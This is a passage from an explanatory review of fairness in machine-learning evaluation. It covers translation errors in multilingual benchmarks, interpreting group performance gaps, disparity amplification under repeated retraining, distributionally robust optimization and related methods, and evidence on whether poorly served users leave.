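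Outsiders still do much of this work. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing AI models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, while third parties covered performance disparities more broadly and rigorously.

### A gap that came mostly from the test

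Faulty tests can also exaggerate a gap. MGSM is a widely used benchmark of 250 grade-school math problems that professional translators put into ten languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French. The low French score was odd, because there is plenty of French training data and the model did much better in Swahili.

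Part of the problem was that the program that read the models' answers was written for English number formatting, so it misread a French "2.000", which means two thousand. Fixing this raised the French score by about 10 points. The other part was mistranslation. In one German problem, a discount on every second glass became a discount on each additional glass. Correcting the questions raised the French score by another 8.4 points. The English score also rose by 2 points, because some of the original problems were ambiguous. The gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

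Some gaps remained after the corrections. GPT OSS 20B, a smaller model, solved 81.2% of the problems in Swahili, compared with 99.6% in English. The corrected test may also be somewhat too easy. Peter and colleagues looked for faults in questions that most strong models got wrong, then retranslated or rephrased them until models could solve them. They could have changed some correct translations that were simply hard for models in that language.

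Mistranslation affects other benchmarks too. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied machine translations of five benchmarks into European languages. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, after accounting for whether the model could solve the English version and whether the English text was itself faulty. One French item translated "wrong" in the moral sense as "faux", which means "false". Correcting for the errors changed the models' scores more than their ranking, so a translated benchmark can be good enough for choosing the best model and still misstate how much worse models perform in a language than in English.

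Translation can also make a test too easy. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes questions whose grammatical gender gives away the right answer, because the translators handled the questions and the answer options separately.

### When a sound test still shows a gap

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible model will often score differently across groups. So even with correct labels and enough people, a performance gap does not prove that a better model was possible with the same features.

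Suppose a model misclassifies 2% of patients with clear symptoms and 30% of those with ambiguous symptoms, in both groups, and no model could do better with the recorded features. If 10% of group A and 40% of group B have ambiguous symptoms, the error rate is 4.8% for group A and 13.2% for group B.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted comparison to the usual scores for each group. In this example, an evaluator would take all patients from both groups and give more weight to those with ambiguous symptoms until they made up 40% of the total, as they do in group B. The weighted error rate is 13.2%, the same as group B's own, so the mix of symptoms accounts for the difference. In general, for a group a and a characteristic V that the evaluator wants to hold equal,

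Tₐ = average error in group a − weighted average error in the whole population,

where each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with the same V belongs to group a. If Tₐ is zero, differences in V can explain why the group's error rate differs from the overall one.

The hard part is choosing V, because the right choice depends on a causal assumption about how the groups differ:

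| Assumption | What to hold equal |
|---|---|
| The same features imply the same risk, but the groups have different features | Features |
| The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | True outcome |
| The same features imply different risks in the two groups | Predicted risk, provided the model is the best possible for each group |

Holding the true outcome equal works only if the model does not use group membership as an input. Holding features equal has the same requirement, unless the model is already the best possible for each group.

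Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in features explained a good part of the gaps in predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, but they generally did not in predicting whether someone had public health insurance. In that task, adding a person's group to the model's inputs improved predictions for nearly every group.

A Tₐ of zero does not show that a gap is unavoidable. In the example with ambiguous symptoms, a badly trained model with a 50% error rate on ambiguous cases in both groups would pass the same check. The evaluator would still need to find out whether more data or better features could lower that error rate. Meanwhile, the model would make more mistakes on patients in group B.

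Selection bias is harder to handle because the people who would reveal the problem are missing from the data. If inclusion depends only on recorded features or on group membership, the best model for each group in the data is also the best for the people left out. It may not be if inclusion depends on both the outcome and the group. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in group B with certain symptoms have a disease, but half of those 20 never reach a hospital. The records then contain 10 cases among 90 people, a rate of 11% instead of 20%. A model that fits these records perfectly will underestimate the risk in group B, and a test set from the same hospital will not reveal the error. Weighting can correct this only if the evaluator makes an explicit assumption about who is missing and why.

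## How repeated retraining can widen a gap

In the last example, half of the sick people in group B were missing from the hospital's records before anyone trained a model. A model can also cause people to be missing from its later training data. If a speech recognizer keeps misunderstanding non-native speakers, some of them will stop using it. The company will then have fewer of their recordings the next time it trains, and the performance gap can grow. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call this growth over successive rounds of retraining "disparity amplification."

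The loop starts with average-loss training, in which a small group counts for little, so it tends to get worse service and lose more of its users. At the next retraining it counts for even less. For each group k,

λ_k(t+1) = λ_k(t) · ν(R_k) + b_k.

Here λ_k(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, and R_k is the group's risk. The retention function ν gives the share of users who stay, given that risk, and b_k is the number of new users who arrive each round.

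Suppose users leave in proportion to the error rate, so that ν(R) = 1 − R. A group with 1,000 users, an error rate of 10% and 100 new arrivals keeps 900 users and gains 100, so its size doesn't change. If the error rate rises to 20% and stays there, the group shrinks to 900, then 820, and eventually settles at 500. But if the group's share of the training data falls as it shrinks, the next model may serve it even worse.

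### How a 1% imbalance grows

A fixed point is a set of user numbers that a round of retraining leaves unchanged. It is stable if small disturbances shrink from round to round, and unstable if they grow. Chance always disturbs the numbers a little, so a model that serves two groups equally well will keep doing so only if the fixed point is stable.

In Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest example, two groups have equal numbers of new arrivals. The right answer is −1 for group A and +1 for group B, but the model must give everyone the same answer θ. The loss is the squared distance between θ and the right answer, and a fraction ν(x) = e^(−x) of a group with loss x stays. When the groups are the same size, minimizing the average loss gives θ = 0. Both groups then have a loss of 1, and 1/e, or about 37%, of each group stays. This is a fair fixed point, because the groups remain equal in size and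 retraining gives θ = 0 again.

Now suppose group A is larger than its fixed-point size by a small fraction d, and group B is smaller by the same fraction.

- The average of all the right answers is now −d, so the new model's answer moves to −d.
- Group A's loss falls to (1 − d)², or about 1 − 2d. Group B's rises to about 1 + 2d.
- The share of group A that stays is about (1 + 2d)/e. Group A was already larger by a factor of 1 + d, and (1 + d)(1 + 2d) is about 1 + 3d.
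- New arrivals are equal, so they add nothing to the difference.

After one round, the imbalance is therefore 3d/e, or about 1.10d. At 10% growth per round, an imbalance of 1% becomes 10% in about 24 rounds. The table shows how the model's answer and the groups' losses change as the imbalance grows.

| Share of users, A / B | Model's answer | Loss, A / B | Users who stay, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
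| 50% / 50% | 0 | 1 / 1 | 37% / 37% |
| 50.5% / 49.5% | −0.01 | 0.98 / 1.02 | 37.5% / 36.1% |
| 55% / 45% | −0.1 | 0.81 / 1.21 | 44% / 30% |
| 75% / 25% | −0.5 | 0.25 / 2.25 | 78% / 11% |
| Almost 100% / almost 0% | −1 | 0 / 4 | 100% / 2% |

Group B never disappears completely, because new people keep trying the product. But almost all of them leave after one round, while group A keeps growing.

Hashimoto and colleagues also derive a general condition. For K groups of equal size and equal risk, the fixed point is unstable if

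ρ > (1 − ν) / (−ν′/K),

where ν′ is the slope of the retention function. The number ρ measures how strongly the groups' risks react to a change in the mix of users. It is the largest eigenvalue of ∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ, where ∇L lists how fast each group's risk changes as the answer moves (here 2 and −2) and the Hessian H is the curvature of the average loss. In this example H is 2; the paper prints its inverse, 1/2. That makes ρ = (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The right-hand side is 2(e − 1), or about 3.44, so the condition agrees that the fair answer is unstable.

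Impatient users don't always make things worse. With ν(x) = e^(−2x), the same calculation gives a factor of 5/e², or 0.68, and a small imbalance dies out. At the fixed point, only 14% of users stay, so most of the training data comes from new arrivals, who are evenly split. A large enough imbalance can still grow.

No retention function helps if the loss is the distance instead of its square. Average-loss training then chooses the median, which is −1 whenever group A has even one more member than group B.

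A developer who knows which group each user belongs to can stop the gap from widening by giving the two groups equal total weight in training, whatever their numbers. This keeps the answer at 0, so both groups keep 37% of their users, and the imbalance shrinks to 37% of its size each round.

### Protecting groups nobody has labeled

Many companies don't know which group a user belongs to, or which groups to look for. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model to do well on the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance, instead of on the average. The developer only has to supply α_min, a lower limit on the share of the smallest group worth protecting.

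Suppose that share is 20%. One reweighting gives each member of the group a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 0, so the average loss over the reweighted data equals the group's risk. If the set of allowed reweightings includes this one, the worst-case average loss is at least as high as the group's risk. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore limits the risk of every group above the minimum size, without having to identify the groups.

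The distance is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (weight − 1)² over the original data. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a radius of (1/α_min − 1)², or 16 for a 20% share, is large enough. This is larger than necessary because the reweighting just described has a divergence of only 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 1² = 4. A radius of 16 therefore also guards against many reweightings that correspond to no group of that size.

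An equivalent form, called the dual, shows what DRO does to individual examples:

worst-case risk = the minimum over η of C · √(average of (loss − η)₊²) + η.

The subscript + means that losses below the threshold η count as zero, and C is a constant that grows with the radius. With a threshold of 0.5, a loss of 0.3 has no effect on training, a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.2² = 0.04, and a loss of 0.9 contributes 0.4² = 0.16. Training therefore concentrates on the people with the highest losses. Developers can treat η as a setting to tune, so DRO needs only a small change to ordinary training.

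Hashimoto and colleagues also give a condition under which this protection lasts from round to round. Suppose users leave in proportion to the error rate, no group ever keeps more than 90% of its users, and a group supplies half of the new arrivals. That group's share of users will stay above 20% as long as its error rate is at most 25%. To check such a condition, a company would have to know how its users respond to errors, which the researchers concede is hard in practice.

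### A simulation and a survey

The researchers first tested DRO on simulated users in two clusters. The best straight-line boundary for either cluster classified only 50% of the other correctly, but one shared boundary worked well for both. Each group started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 per round, and users left in proportion to the error rate. With average-loss training, accuracy was high and similar for both groups at first, but on most runs one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds. That group had become slightly smaller by chance, and the model then improved on the larger group while getting worse on the smaller one. DRO stayed stable at about 80% accuracy. Even when the minority was only 1% of the data, DRO kept its accuracy at 75%, which fits Rolf and colleagues' finding that reweighting helps most when a group is very scarce.

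The second test involved real people and an autocomplete system. Hashimoto and colleagues used 366,361 tweets, which an earlier project had sorted into estimated African-American English and Standard American English. They trained bigram models, which predict the next word from the previous one alone, on five mixes of these tweets, with the African-American English share ranging from 10% to 90%. For each mix, they used both average-loss training and DRO.

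Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then copied ten tweets each by clicking on an on-screen keyboard with autocomplete suggestions. Each combination of model and dialect had 50 workers, for 1,000 in all. With DRO, median satisfaction among those copying African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English.

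"Retention" in this study is the share of participants who said they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers did not observe whether anyone stayed or left. The satisfaction score came from a question about how happy participants were with the whole task, which included entering every letter with a mouse. The researchers fitted curves to these answers and used the update rule to calculate what would happen over time. Participants were copying tweets assigned to them, so the minority results show how well the system handled a dialect, but may not show how speakers of that dialect would react to it.

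The workers' comments suggest that they valued correct suggestions for slang more than those for common words. The training loss did not give slang extra weight, so it was an imperfect predictor of whether people would stay.

### Outliers, loose bounds and later methods

DRO gives the most weight to the examples a model gets most wrong, and some of those are mislabeled. If someone has marked a healthy X-ray as diseased, a good model will have a high loss on it, and DRO will push the model toward reproducing the mistake. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a method can protect unknown groups and resist outliers at the same time.

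Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, partly solve the problem of telling a neglected group's errors from random labeling mistakes. They expect the group's errors to cluster among people with similar features and labels, and the labeling mistakes to be scattered. Their method trains a second model, the adversary, to find regions of the data where the first model does badly and give them more weight in training. A simple adversary cannot single out scattered mistakes. In their experiments on income, law school and reoffending data, a linear adversary worked best, and the method improved results for the worst-served group more than the alternatives did.

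It still performed worse when labels were noisy. The most worrying label errors are systematic. If doctors miss a disease mainly in one group, the faulty labels may form the kind of region the adversary is designed to find. DRO has the opposite problem when a model reproduces the doctors' mistakes perfectly, because the recorded losses are low and DRO has nothing to correct.

The bound on group risk can also be very loose. Suppose a model gets 20% of people wrong in every group. If α_min is 20%, the worst reweighting puts all its weight on the people the model got wrong. The worst-case error rate is then 100%, which is a true upper bound on every group's error rate but not a useful one. The bound is tightest when losses differ a lot between groups and little within them. Otherwise, DRO may give the most weight to a few difficult cases from a group the model already works well for.

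Even unreliable information about groups can help here. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, consider developers who have only a rough guide to group membership, such as a zip code. A model might meet a limit on differences in approval rates, for example, for the recorded groups but exceed it for the true groups. If the guide misclassifies at most 10% of each group and gets the groups' sizes right, the model can exceed the limit by at most 10 percentage points. Their version of DRO prevents this by enforcing the limit for every set of true groups consistent with the 10% figure. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) applies the same idea to AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

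Another approach does not use α_min. In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) make individual losses as similar as possible without letting the average loss rise. If everyone has the same loss, every group, however small, has the same average loss. This method narrowed gaps considerably when the model predicted a number, but usually not when it predicted a category. The researchers attribute the difference to accuracy being a coarse measure, since it counts each prediction only as right or wrong.

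Hashimoto and colleagues call their method, DRO, unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions. DRO protects whichever group the model has high losses on, and that may not be a group that has suffered discrimination. An institution making these decisions would need to directly check the groups it is worried about.

Keeping a group from shrinking also requires knowing why people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same update rule but requires the model to meet a fairness criterion at each round. It finds that one group can still shrink under common criteria, such as giving both groups the same rate of positive decisions or of false positives. If people leave because of errors, equal losses will keep the groups' shares steady, provided both groups react to errors in the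 same way, but equal approval rates won't. Loan applicants may care more about being turned down, in which case equal losses could be the wrong target.

### Do poorly served users leave?

The clearest recent evidence about the retention function comes from chatbots that refuse requests. A language model's answers are partly random, so it sometimes refuses one request and answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness as a natural experiment on English conversation logs from 15 models. In seven of the 13 cases with precise enough estimates, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect.

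This supports the assumption that bad service drives some people away, but only within a single conversation. Someone who gives up on one request may return the next day. Kireyev also did not compare groups of users. The estimate was positive in one of the six unclear cases, apparently because persistent users kept retrying the refused request. Bad service can therefore produce more data from the people it fails, at least for a while.

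Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, compared 147 countries and found that about 10% of working-age people used AI where the main language had little online text. After accounting for income, electricity, internet access and age, they estimated that the figure would have been about 12% without the language disadvantage. In the update rule, b_k is smaller when fewer people start using AI. Hashimoto and colleagues hold b_k constant, so if poor service also puts off newcomers, their model understates the feedback. But Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the gap from 2024 to 2025. One year is a short time to look for amplification, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest change in either direction.

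People can also stay and change how they use a system. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 54,841 users of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in 2024. In Asia and Africa, far more people used it mainly in English than the estimated number of English speakers would suggest. Languages in which models scored poorly on a benchmark were generally used less than a hundredth as often as English. A company that retrained on these conversations would get very little text in those languages even if every user stayed. The study cannot show that poor performance caused the switch to English. It also left out people with fewer than five conversations, who may include those who gave up fastest.

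Poor service in Spanish could also reduce the amount of English data that bilingual users provide. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) asked bilingual participants to write charity advertisements with an AI assistant, one in English and one in Spanish. Those who began with the Spanish assistant relied less on the English one afterwards. Hashimoto and colleagues' model does not include this effect, because each group's retention depends only on its own risk.

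Two studies found no clear evidence that worse treatment makes users leave. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) studied an online platform where minority drivers faced discrimination from customers. New minority drivers were no more likely to leave than other new drivers, and minority drivers overall were more likely to stay. The discrimination came from people rather than a model's errors, but it shows that users with few alternatives may stay despite poor treatment. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports an experiment on a job-matching platform that steered more attention to overlooked users. The odds of leaving were about 5% lower among those who had previously received the least attention, but the difference was not statistically significant.

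None of these studies demonstrates disparity amplification in a deployed system, where poor service drives away a group's users and retraining then makes the model worse for that group. To show this, researchers would need each group's error rates and user numbers over several retrainings, as well as the share of new training data that came from current users. If a company buys recordings or collects a fixed amount of data from each group, losing users may not change how much training data comes from each group.

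Part of the loop would be easier to test. Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of an improved model as a natural experiment. If the model gets much better in one language, researchers can check whether people start using that language more. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), which discusses AI for speakers of Hakka, a Chinese minority language, adds that such studies need to follow users long enough to tell a lasting change from the appeal of something new.
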